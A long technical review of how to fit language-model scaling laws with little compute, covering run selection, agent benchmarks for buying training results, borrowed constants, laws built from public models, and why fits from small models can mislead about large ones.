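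Lourie and colleagues estimate how large this search has to be. If a developer trains M models of one size with random settings, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of settings that effectively matter near the optimum. If reaching a given gap takes 100 runs when γ is 2, it takes about 14 when γ is 1 and 858 when γ is 3. In their experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew. The formula is a rough guide because it leaves out random variation between repeated runs.

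Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, treat the search for settings and the choice of scale as one problem. They use Bayesian optimization, in which a surrogate model predicts the loss of every untried run along with its uncertainty, and the next run is one that could plausibly have a very low loss. They add two changes:

- *A growing window.* The search may choose only runs up to the next level of compute above those it has already tried, so it learns which settings work before it reaches the expensive runs.
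- *Filled-in results.* The surrogate supplies a predicted loss for every run that the search has not bought, and the law goes through the frontier of the completed grid.

They replayed the search on an existing grid of English-language models and compared the results with a law fitted to the whole grid. With both changes, the search matched that law's constants using about a tenth of the compute it needed without the window, and as little as a hundredth of what it needed without either change. The law from the search differed from the full-grid law at 10^25 FLOPs by an average of 1.1% after using 1% of the grid's compute, and by 0.22% after using 5%.

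A difference of 1.1% is large at that scale, equivalent to about a fourfold increase in compute under the refitted law from *Chinchilla Scaling*. The standard deviation over ten repeats was 1.8%, so some of the searches did much worse than the average. These figures also measure agreement between two fits of the same formula, so if the formula is wrong, both laws will be wrong.

Searching for low losses can also make the data too narrow. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares ways of choosing runs for language models and for models that match images to text. Each method must forecast results at 20 times the compute of the largest run it may train. CARBS, a Bayesian search that concentrates on promising regions, traced the frontier best, but its runs were so similar that they gave poor forecasts of the best model size. The plain grids of Hoffmann and colleagues gave good forecasts of that size. No combination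 of selection method and formula was best everywhere.

*ScAn-Bench* replaces real training with a statistical model fitted to about 1,000 runs for each type of model. For language models, its predictions of the losses of held-out runs had a root-mean-square error of 0.27, so small differences between the methods mean little. The failure of the narrow search is easier to believe, because a slope fitted over a narrow range of sizes is uncertain.

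### Buying runs without knowing the formula

Developers often have to choose the formula and the runs together. SLDBench v2, which Meng and colleagues released in October 2026, tests how well AI agents (language models that can write and run code) do this.

Meng and colleagues gathered 127 sets of finished experiments and kept the 30 for which a standard power-law formula, the reference law, reached an R² of at most 0.8, so the tasks are harder than usual. Each task divides its runs into groups, such as model architectures, that share a formula but may have different constants. In one setting, the agent gets all the candidate results at once. In the other, it gets only a price list, buys results in batches, and stops when it chooses. It has an hour and no spending limit, and it is told that the report will show its spending next to its accuracy. Eight agent systems attempted every task three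 times in each setting.

The table gives the median R² on the hidden larger training runs. "Lost variation" is the share of buying attempts in which the agent skipped a group or bought too few different training runs to separate effects that could have been separated with all the runs on the price list.

| Model | R², given all results | R², buying results | Median cost, share of pool | Lost variation |
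|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 17.8% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.73 | 0.54 | 21.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.51 | 35.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.40 | 5.4% | 34% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.74 | 0.35 | 3.4% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.26 | 7.8% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 17.6% | 29% |

When the systems were given all the results, their median scores were nearly equal, between 0.72 and 0.75, and all of them clearly beat the reference law's 0.46. When they had to buy the results, the medians ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. Much of the drop came from complete failures, meaning runs that produced no score or scored no better than predicting the average of the hidden results. The share of these runs rose from 11% to 32%.

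The drop must come from which results the agents bought, not from buying them in stages. In 67 runs, the agent eventually bought the entire pool, and these runs did about as well as the matching runs that got all the results at the start.

Most of the eight systems bought cheap candidates first. Hy4-Preview, for example, bought 40% of the candidates for 3.4% of the cost. Systems that spent less tended to have a larger rise in failures, but the amount spent does not explain accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median with one of the smallest budgets, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3 spent almost the same and ended 0.32 apart. Lost variation does not explain accuracy either, because Claude Opus 5.5 lost variation in almost half of its runs. An agent can still predict accurately despite a gap in its data if its formula fills the gap correctly.

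Some gaps in coverage led to very poor predictions. On a task about batch size and learning rate, one Hy4-Preview run collected 51 results but none for batch sizes of 64 or 128 at a learning rate of 10^-4. The hidden set included both combinations, and the run's R² was −83.

A single attempt is also a poor measure of how well a system performs. Depending on the system, R² changed sign between the three attempts on 20% to 47% of the tasks. Taking the best of three attempts at each task raises the median R² for DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.54 to 0.76, which matches the median of its best attempts when it had all the results. A developer cannot pick the best attempt without knowing the hidden losses, but the improvement suggests that the agents often had enough money to succeed and spent it on the wrong runs.

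### What simple buying rules achieve

To separate the choice of runs from the choice of formula, Meng and colleagues fitted the reference law to runs chosen by four rules that never look at a result:

- *Cheapest first* buys the cheapest candidates in the pool.
- *Random* buys candidates in random order.
- *Cheapest per group* goes round the groups and buys the next-cheapest candidate in each.
- *Price spread* also goes round the groups, but in each it buys the cheapest candidate, then the most expensive, then the one in the middle, and so on.

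Every rule skips candidates that no longer fit the budget. The table gives the median R² over the 30 tasks.

| Share of pool cost | Cheapest first | Random | Cheapest per group | Price spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −1.10 | −0.31 | −2.54 | −0.53 |
| 2% | −0.81 | −0.08 | −1.46 | −0.01 |
| 5% | −0.18 | 0.00 | −0.66 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.15 | −0.28 | 0.17 |
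| 50% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Covering every group with its cheapest runs was the worst rule at every budget below the full pool. Price spread goes through the same groups in the same order and did far better, so the range of scale within a group matters more than the number of groups covered. Random choice, which also spreads purchases over the price range, did about as well as price spread. It had a higher median at four of the seven partial budgets that Meng and colleagues tested.

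All the rules needed far more of the pool than SL² did. At 10% of the cost, the best of them had an R² of 0.09, against 0.46 for the full pool. One cause is that the rules ignore both the results and the target. Another is the number of constants in the reference law, which gives every group its own floor, plus an amplitude and an exponent for each input variable. Task T22 has 22 groups and three input variables, so the law has seven constants per group, or 154 in total, and the price list has only 173 runs. No choice of runs could save much with such a law. A developer who wants to buy less has to assume that the groups share some constants.

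### An assumption that nobody tested

T22 also shows how sharing constants can go wrong. Its runs train 11 image-model architectures, each with two training methods, CLIP and MaMMUT, and the law has to predict the trained model's error at labeling image regions. The most expensive candidate costs 15,000 times as much as the cheapest. Candidates train on at most 0.64 billion samples, while the hidden runs train on 0.64 billion to 3.07 billion.

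DeepSeek V4 Pro bought all eight runs in each of four cheap groups and used them to learn the shape of the curve. In 14 other groups, it bought only the two smallest runs, with 1.28 million and 3.07 million samples. It then submitted the law

error = E + A/D^0.05

in which each group has its own E and A, but all of them share the exponent 0.05. The agent paid 4.4% of the full-pool cost for 78 results, and its R² was −10.8. The 14 groups with two runs produced 96% of the squared error. In the worst group, the forecasts were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

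The two runs in a sparse group are so close together that the forecast depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, the law predicts a fall in error from 3.07 million to 3.07 billion samples that is 6.5 times the fall between the two measured runs. With an exponent of 0.3, the predicted fall is 2.9 times the measured one. If the measured fall was 0.05, the two predictions differ by 0.18. More cheap runs in the same groups would have done little to determine the exponent. One larger run in each of a few sparse groups would have shown whether the exponent carried over from the cheap ones.

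SL² might have selected such a run if its plausible fits had included one with a different exponent for each group, because the fits' predictions would have differed most for the large runs. But SL² uses only fits of the formula it is given. If that formula assumes a shared exponent, every fit does too, so the between-fit part of the uncertainty cannot show that the assumption is wrong.

### A purchasing rule

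The two benchmarks agree that price is a poor reason to buy a run. In Li and colleagues' tests, buying the cheapest runs first was the worst method at every budget, and in those of Meng and colleagues it usually lost to random choice. They also show complementary weaknesses. SL² spends well but relies on the formula it gets, while the agents can change the formula but often leave its assumptions untested. A developer can combine the strengths of both:

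1. Write down the target runs, the candidates with their prices, and at least two formulas. One of them should share fewer constants between groups than the other.
2. Buy a cheap first set of about 2.5 runs per constant. Change the variables independently of each other, so that their effects can be told apart.
3. Wherever a formula borrows a constant from other groups or sizes, buy at least one run near the top of the affordable range to test it.
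4. Fit every formula from many starting points and keep all the fits that match the results about equally well. Among the remaining candidates, buy the one that should most reduce the disagreement about the target, divided by cost^0.4.
5. Forecast each expensive run before adding it to the fit. If the forecast misses by much more than the random variation between runs, go back to the formulas.
6. Stop when the remaining fits agree closely enough for the decision, or when no affordable run could separate them.

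Neither study tested these steps together. The exponent of 0.4 and the size of the first set come from Li and colleagues' benchmark, where neither value was critical.

Step 6 matters because settling some disagreements between fits takes too much compute. With the five runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, lowering the floor by 0.05 changed the forecast at 10^22 by about 0.75%. The two fits differ by 0.002 at 10^20, far less than the random variation of 0.008 between repeated runs. They differ by only 0.0085 at 10^21, so a run there would not reliably show which floor is right, even though it would take seven times the compute of the first five together. In this case the developer should stop buying runs and include the 0.75% in the forecast's uncertainty.

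## Using results from other model families and from untuned runs

The law L(N,D) has five constants, and a developer does not have to estimate all of them from new runs. They can take some constants from a published family of models, use runs with poor training settings, or predict the loss of a model that nobody has trained. Each approach saves compute but adds an assumption, usually that a new family behaves like an old one.

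### Borrowing the size term

A and α are the most expensive constants to estimate because they require models of several sizes. A single learning curve, by contrast, covers many values of D. Choshen and colleagues therefore fixed A and α at values that Muennighoff and colleagues had published for other models, and fitted E, B and β to the checkpoints of one model size. The forecast for a larger model trained on the same number of tokens is then

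L(N2,D) = L(N1,D) − A · (N1^(−α) − N2^(−α))

The forecast starts with the new run's loss at the smaller size and subtracts the drop in loss taken from the published family. Under the refitted law from *Chinchilla Scaling*, going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.18, or about 8%, so a 10% error in the drop would change the forecast by less than 1%.

For OLMo, a family of open models, forecasts from checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model came within 1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's loss. The same approach failed for OPT. Forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter model missed by 37% from the 8.7-billion model, 25% from the 13-billion model and 15% from the 30-billion model. The first two errors are larger than the 18% average error from assuming no improvement at all.

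A wrong size term probably explains at most part of the 37% error, because the refitted law gives an 8.7-billion-parameter model a total size penalty of only 0.17, far too little to cause an error that large. The constants fitted to a single OPT curve were probably poor too, since the early part of OPT's curves also spoiled other fits.

Other evidence suggests that families have something in common. When Choshen and colleagues compared the five fitted constants across families, three principal components (independent directions of variation) explained 99.49% of the variance. The logarithm of A rose in a straight line with α, and the logarithm of B did the same with β. If ln A = p + qα, the size penalty is

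ln(A/N^α) = p + α(q − ln N)

so every family has the same penalty at the size where ln N = q, and the families differ only in how fast the penalty falls from there. Part of this pattern may come from the fitting. The runs determine the penalty well at the sizes they cover but leave its slope uncertain, so a fit that gets α wrong gets A wrong in a matching way.

A developer who borrows α should therefore take A from the same fit. Combining the refitted A of 482 with Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34, instead of the refitted 0.3478, raises the size penalty at 29 billion parameters by 21% and the total loss by 1.1%. The encoder–decoder family T5-Pile does not follow the pattern, and four families that trained on the same text several times have a different relation between B and β.

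### Learning from runs with poor settings

The direct way to find a rule for the best batch size, as in Step Law, is to fit a power law to the winner of each sweep. Schaipp's three-term law, published in July 2026, uses the losing runs as well. It splits the training tokens D into the batch size M, in tokens, and the number of steps K, so that D = MK:

L(N,M,K) = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

At a fixed D, a larger batch shrinks the third term but leaves fewer steps, which increases the fourth. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best batch size:

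M* = (βB/γC)^(1/(β+γ)) · D^(γ/(β+γ))

A run with a batch that is much too large still provides information about all four terms, so the fit does not need a complete sweep.

Schaipp tested this on the Step Law runs. He held out the largest token budget for each model size, which left 246 runs, and then kept only one, two or three randomly chosen batch sizes for each combination of model size and token budget. The table shows the batch sizes that the fitted rules recommend, in millions of tokens. For comparison, the published Step Law rule gives 1.1 million at 100 billion training tokens and 15.4 million at 10 trillion.

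| Batch sizes kept | Runs | Three-term law, 100 billion | Direct fit, 100 billion | Three-term law, 10 trillion | Direct fit, 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 246 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 15.3 | 7.6 |
| Three | 102 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 16.6 | 7.1 |
| Two | 68 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 13.8 | 1.5 |
| One | 34 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 17.4 |

With two batch sizes, or 28% of the runs, the three-term law stays within about 10% of the Step Law rule even at 10 trillion tokens, while the direct fit recommends a tenth of the Step Law batch size. Schaipp estimates that a fourfold range of batch sizes wastes at most 5% of the compute, so only the direct fit's error is large enough to matter. With only one batch size, the direct fit has no sweep to choose from and follows the random selection, so it is close to the rule only by chance.

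The direct fit was also inaccurate with complete sweeps. It matched the Step Law rule only when Schaipp added the hidden runs, which had the largest token budgets. The three-term law therefore makes some of the largest-budget runs unnecessary, as well as the redundant ones.

The law predicts the loss itself much less well. On the Step Law data, the fitted floor E was about zero, which is impossible for real text, and the size constants differed greatly on a second dataset. At the best batch size, the law reduces to the form L(N,D) with a token exponent of 0.079, whereas a direct fit of L(N,D) gives 0.336. The law is therefore useful for choosing a batch size but not for splitting compute between parameters and tokens. The data points are also the best results of learning-rate sweeps, selected from roughly 3,000 runs in total.

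The team behind the MIST chemistry models avoided many of those sweeps by including the training settings in the law. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, they multiply L(N,D) by a penalty for each setting λ:

exp(c · (ln λ − ln λ*)²)

λ* is the best value of the setting, and c measures how much the loss rises when the setting deviates from it. If c is 0.05, a learning rate twice the best one raises the loss by 2.4%. The fit estimates c and λ* along with the other constants, so a run with a poor learning rate can still help determine A and α.

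The MIST team also used a Bayesian fit, which starts from a probability distribution for each constant, called a prior, based on earlier work. For example, other studies had found that the best learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, so the team gave that exponent a prior centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The fit used 138 runs and took less than one CPU-hour. The penalties reduced the average error from 38.5% to 29.1%, which is still far too high for forecasting a loss, though the rank correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.81.

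### Predicting a model that nobody has trained

The surrogates used to prune weak models during training mostly need the first part of each curve. In an earlier paper, *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025), the same group tried to predict complete learning curves for models that had not started training. They arranged 30 nanoGPT models in a grid of five widths and six depths. They then used a Gaussian process in which all models share an average curve, and each width has a hidden variable that describes how its curves relate to those of other widths. If the 24-layer and 48-layer curves are known at several widths, the process can use that relationship to predict the 48-layer curve at a width where only the 24-layer curve is known.

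They hid some of the curves, predicted them, and fitted a frontier law to the real and predicted curves together. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. The table shows three choices of hidden curves.

| Hidden set | Compute for the known curves | Average error of predicted losses | Slope of the law | AbC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quad | 21% of the full grid | 0.12 | −0.043 | 0.52 ± 0.07 |
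| Tri | 34% | 0.10 | −0.052 | 0.16 ± 0.17 |
| T1 | 85% | 0.12 | −0.059 | 0.11 ± 0.22 |
| None | 100% | | −0.056 | |

The 30 models had final losses between 2.60 and 3.36, so an error of 0.12 is about 4% of the loss. A second kind of Gaussian process, which groups similar curves but does not model how widths are related, had errors of 0.18 to 0.20. With only 12 curves in the grid, both had errors of 0.21.

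The set that took the least compute gave a poor scaling law. A slope that is 0.013 too shallow adds a 3% error for each tenfold increase in compute. The paper describes T1 as hiding the five largest models, but the saving of 9.3 × 10^19 FLOPs is about what the largest model alone takes, so T1 probably hid only that one. Tri is the most attractive of the three, though the variation in its AbC was as large as the average.

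Schram and colleagues also tested ways to choose which model to train next. They began with the shallowest model at each width, and at each step added the curve whose predictions varied most over ten refits, averaged over its 11 points. This rule gave more consistent scaling laws than random choice. Training the largest model first gave a similar AbC, but it took more compute and its results varied more.

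They also predicted the performance of translation models better than simple baselines did. In one test, they used the learning curves of models with 175 million and 615 million parameters to extrapolate the last nine points of a 1.2-billion-parameter model's curve.

### Learning what scaling curves look like

A developer can also use knowledge of the general shape of curves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a small Transformer on 1.6 million synthetic curves, which serve as its prior. The network takes the observed part of a new curve and outputs a probability distribution for the rest in a single pass, without fitting any constants to that curve.

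The researchers generated three kinds:

- curves that fall throughout, following one of two published formulas
- falling curves with one to three breaks, where the formula or its constants change
- curves that fall, rise and fall again, a pattern known as double descent

They then cut each curve into an observed part and a part to predict. They never placed the cut before a break between two falling segments, because an unexpected break is impossible to forecast. The network therefore learned that a falling curve keeps its current trend, which is also the assumption behind an ordinary scaling law.

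The next table gives the root-mean-square error of the logarithm of the prediction, where 0.03 is roughly a 3% error. The fitted formulas range from a plain power law to a power law with breaks.

| Curves | Learned prior | Best fitted formula | Earlier network for general learning curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| Language and translation (44) | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
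| Choshen and colleagues' collection (192) | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| Double descent (16) | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.071 |

The network's advantage is largest for irregular curves. On a subset of smooth language-model curves, a simple formula had an error of 0.0009 and the network 0.0013, so a developer whose runs already form a smooth curve gains nothing from the network. Lee and colleagues set the prior by eye to resemble real curves from several fields, some of which may have been similar to the test curves. The network failed most clearly on a curve that turned upward after a single falling segment, a change it had no way to predict.

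The network's uncertainty estimates were generally better calibrated than those from Bayesian fits of the formulas. When the researchers started with four observed points and repeatedly added the point where its predictions were least certain, its forecasts improved steadily. However, it predicts a curve along only one variable, so it cannot replace L(N,D) for deciding how to divide compute between N and D.

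In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on public checkpoints from 144 real runs, covering six model sizes and 24 sets of training text. The network predicts accuracy on 66 benchmarks from the first 20% of a run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a logistic curve that relates accuracy to loss, even though the logistic curve was given the true future loss. On families outside the training set, including one that is not a pure Transformer, the logistic curve's error was about four times as high as on new seeds of models in the training set.

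### Laws from public models

Work on scaling laws that need no new training largely goes back to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). It uses benchmark scores from 77 public models in 21 families to fit laws that predict benchmark accuracy rather than loss. Models from different families reach very different scores with the same compute C, so a single law in C does not fit them all.

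Their solution was to replace compute with a few measures of capability. They kept three principal components of the scores, which explain about 97% of the variation. The first, a weighted average of all the scores, explains nearly 80%. The law then has two parts:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

logit(accuracy) = w · S + b

S is the list of three capability values, and θ_f and ν_f are constants for family f. The second equation applies to every family, so a fit of w and b for a new benchmark can use all the public models. The fit can also include proprietary models, because S comes from their scores and does not require knowing their compute.

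Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the performance of 30 larger ones. The typical error on two-digit multiplication was 10 percentage points, compared with 35 for a law based on compute. On questions in Persian, the errors were 6 and 14 points. The researchers also published forecasts in advance and checked them four months later against 20 new models. A developer can evaluate far fewer than 47 models, since forecasts from 12 of them, chosen by V-optimal design, were close to those from the full set.

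Developers cannot use these laws to decide how to pretrain a model, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge. A forecast for a new model needs either its scores on the standard benchmarks, which means it must already exist, or the constants θ_f and ν_f for its family, which require several models from that family.

In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) reduced that requirement to one model. Their law gives each family its own starting level for each skill but assumes all families improve at the same rate as model size and training tokens grow. They collected data on 30 families and 12 benchmarks, and tested the law by holding out one family at a time.

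The shared rate is a strong assumption. In Ruan and colleagues' data, a tenfold increase in compute raised the first component by 0.52 for Llama 2 and 0.13 for OPT. Part of that gap may arise because weak models score close to chance and their scores barely change, which the curved form of Sloth's law can account for. Sloth's law also treats size and tokens separately, so its slopes are not directly comparable to these.

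Scores near zero are a wider problem, because they show no trend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving small models hints, such as part of the worked solution, and fitting one law to compute and hint level together. Using models in Marin's Delphi series trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, this method forecast the 10^23 FLOP model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary law missed by 13 points. Across the families and benchmarks studied, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

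Published scores have biases of their own. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), earlier work found that scores can look more predictable when developers train on the tested tasks, and that models' release dates confound comparisons between them.

### Checking that a borrowed constant transfers

Before borrowing a constant, a developer should check that the two losses use the same unit. Converting losses from natural-log units to bits multiplies E, A and B by 1.44 but leaves α and β unchanged. A different tokenizer or test text can also change the loss floor, E. The developer should also look for differences that have kept constants from transferring before, such as an encoder–decoder architecture or repeated training text.

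The developer can next train a second model of a different size and forecast its loss before including it in the fit. Suppose the two models have 0.5 billion and 2 billion parameters and each trains on 40 billion tokens. Together the runs take 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 0.6% of a run at 10^23. Under the refitted law, the larger model's loss is 0.174 lower than the smaller model's. If the borrowed constants predicted a drop 20% too large, the forecast would be off by 0.035, about three times the random variation in the difference between two single runs.

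A borrowed constant can pass this test and still be wrong. An α of 0.30 with A set to 208 predicts the same drop between the two models, but it predicts a loss 0.016 lower than the refitted law does at 29 billion parameters, the best size for 10^23 FLOPs. That difference is 0.8% of the loss, about the reduction that 1.5 times the compute would give. The loss of a third model with 8 billion parameters would differ from the forecast by only 0.007, which is within the noise. This limit matters less for a forecast close to the trained sizes, but the shared exponent on task T22 failed over a much longer extrapolation.

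The developer can test the borrowed constants more widely on published families without training any more models. For each family with several sizes, the developer can set aside the largest model's result and forecast it with the borrowed constants. The spread of errors across families is a better estimate of the risk than one successful forecast, since a test on OLMo alone would have suggested an error of 1%.

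When the new runs can determine a constant, the developer can use the published value as a prior instead of fixing it, so that the new data can change the estimate. For example, the ratio α/β is close to 1 for language models, but the MIST fit gave 1.75 for chemical data, with a 95% interval from 1.34 to 2.30. At a ratio of 1.75, doubling the model's size calls for 3.4 times as many tokens, so a developer who had fixed the ratio at 1 would have trained the larger models on too little data.

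## When a cheap fit misleads about large models

A scaling law, like a borrowed constant, can fit every run a developer can afford and still give wrong predictions for the target model, because something changes between the small models and the large one.

### How small models misled the 2020 law

The best-known failure is the law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, in which the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, rather than the C^0.50 of Hoffmann and colleagues. If a developer started from the best model at 10^20 FLOPs, with about 850 million parameters, and followed the 2020 exponent up to 10^23, the model would have 132 billion parameters, 4.5 times the best size under the refitted law from *Chinchilla Scaling*. Its loss would be only 1.6% higher, at 2.064 instead of 2.032, but a run with the best balance of parameters and training tokens could reach the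 same loss with less than half the compute.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the gap to small models and the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the 2020 study left this embedding table out of N. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the table can be more than half of a small one. These are three typical shapes with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens:

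| Layers and width | Parameters without the table | Embedding table | Table's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, width 512 | 19 million | 26 million | 58% |
| 24 layers, width 1,024 | 302 million | 51 million | 15% |
| 48 layers, width 1,600 | 1,475 million | 80 million | 5% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the parameters outside the embedding table grow 78-fold, but total parameters grow only 35-fold. If the refitted law is true for total parameters, the best size grows as C^0.51. A developer who leaves the table out of both the parameter count N and the compute estimate 6ND would find an exponent of about 0.69 between the smallest and largest models. Nearly all of the bias comes from the smaller models, since the exponent is 0.79 between the first two models and 0.57 between the last two. Pearce and Song simulated the Hoffmann study under the conditions of the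 2020 study and also got an exponent close to the one Kaplan and colleagues reported.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result on two collections of web text and then corrected its causes one by one. One cause was the compute of the output layer, which is related to the missing table. They also found two problems with training settings.

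The warmup was too long for short runs. Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. Under the refitted law, the best run at 10^18 FLOPs has only about 2 billion tokens, so the warmup would take up three quarters of it. At 10^20 FLOPs, it would take up 8%. A fixed warmup therefore hurts short runs most, and at low compute it favours smaller models, which can train on more tokens. This makes the best model size appear too small at low compute and appear to grow too fast as compute increases.

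The other problem was using the same optimizer settings at every scale. Once Porian and colleagues tuned them for each scale and made the other corrections, their results agreed closely with Hoffmann and colleagues' law. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that learning-rate decay was the problem, but Porian and colleagues found that careful decay was not essential.

This kind of bias makes the exponent drift as the smallest models are dropped from the fit. In the example, dropping the 19-million model lowers the exponent from 0.69 to 0.57, a change far larger than random variation would cause. The developer should also check that the best learning rate and batch size at each model size fall inside the range tried. If either is at the edge, a better value probably lies beyond it.

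### When the text runs out

*Practical Scaling Laws*, published in May 2026, identifies three structural limitations of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. First, it counts every training token as new, although a large run may have to go through the same text several times. Second, it has no term for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and does worse on unseen text. Third, it sets no upper bound on the loss. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on fewer than about 4 million tokens, the refitted law predicts a loss above 10.37, the loss from random guessing among 32,000 tokens.

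The paper proposes a law that addresses all three:

L(N,D,T) = E + (L0 − E) · h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

In this law, D is the number of distinct tokens and T is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and it is calculated from the vocabulary size rather than fitted. The three parts of h stand for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. When h is small and the text is plentiful, the law reduces to the familiar form.

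The overfitting term sets a limit on useful size. With unlimited training on a fixed text, the best model has

N* = (αa·D^δ / (γc))^(1/(α+γ))

parameters, and larger models do worse. A ladder of models far below N* gives almost no information about c, because the term is too small there to measure. The forecast for a model near or above N* will then be too optimistic, however well the law fits the ladder. The weather models of Subramanian and colleagues, which stopped improving after repeated passes through the same records, probably failed in this way.

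The upper limit can bias a forecast even when every token is new. In the new law, the reducible loss falls more slowly while h is large, so the slope is shallower for small models than for large ones. Suppose the floor is known and the reducible loss is 1.67 at 10^18 FLOPs and 0.74 at 10^20, as under the refitted law. A power law through those two points predicts 0.324 at 10^22. If h is the true power law, the correct value is 0.301, and the forecast of the total loss is 1.1% too high. An estimate of the floor that is too low causes an error in the opposite direction, so the two errors can partly cancel.

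*Practical Scaling Laws* tested several formulas on five published collections of language-model runs by hiding roughly the tenth of each collection that used the most compute. The table gives the typical forecast error for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and for an earlier law by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which tokens count for less each time they are repeated.

| Runs | Hoffmann formula | Muennighoff formula |
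|---|---|---|
| One pass, Hoffmann and colleagues' own | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| One pass, Farseer | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Up to 640 tokens per parameter | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Repeated text | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| One pass, with a learning-rate schedule like the 2020 study's | 9.8% | 8.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the collections cover different ranges, but the two worst cases are the repeated text and the schedule like the 2020 study's. The new law had the lowest median error on every language-model collection and in 16 of 18 tests overall. The two exceptions were small experiments with handwritten digits and children's stories. In the other 16 tests, the best older formula typically had an error 1.5 times as large.

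The drawback is that there are eight constants to fit instead of five. The fit needs runs that vary N, D and T separately, but some can use little compute, because the developer can deliberately limit the text so that even a small run repeats it. Training a small model for one, four and sixteen passes over part of the corpus shows whether held-out loss flattens or rises while training loss keeps falling. If the target model will train on repeated text, the fit needs to include runs that do so too.

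### When the loss is right and the benchmark is wrong

Developers often care about a model's abilities, and a good forecast of loss does not guarantee a good forecast of those. Gadre and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and fitted a law for loss. They then fitted a second curve from loss to the average error rate on a set of benchmarks:

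error = ε − k · exp(−γL)

The scaling law predicted the loss of runs with 300 times the compute of those used to fit it. The benchmark forecasts extrapolated compute by a factor of only 20, because barely trained models score close to chance. The average score across benchmarks was easier to predict than the score on any single one.

A small error in predicted loss can produce a large error in predicted benchmark accuracy. Suppose accuracy follows a logistic curve and climbs from 10% to 90% while the loss falls by 0.2. At the midpoint of the curve, an error of 0.02 in the loss, or 1% of a loss of 2, shifts the predicted accuracy by 11 percentage points. Near the ends of the curve, the same error would have little effect. Hu and colleagues' network predicted benchmark scores better than a logistic curve did, even when the curve was given the true future loss, which suggests that loss also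 leaves out information about what a model has learned.

Loss on a fixed test set also becomes a poor measure when the training text changes. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026) used benchmark scores in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* to compare models trained on public text collections from different years. They repeated runs with several seeds because the scores were noisier than loss.

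The gap is widest for finished products, because developers train models further after pretraining. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. It attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through post-training and reasoning.

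In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not cover reinforcement learning. A developer can check the curve from loss to score by fitting it on some models and testing it on larger ones at the same stage of training, but a curve fitted to pretrained models gives no forecast for a model after reinforcement learning.

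### A law describes one recipe

Even a perfect fit holds only for the training recipe behind it. According to *Practical Scaling Laws*, the fitted constants depend on the architecture, the mix of training text, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and how the developer chose the other settings. If the large run changes any of these, the law fitted to the ladder of smaller runs no longer describes it.

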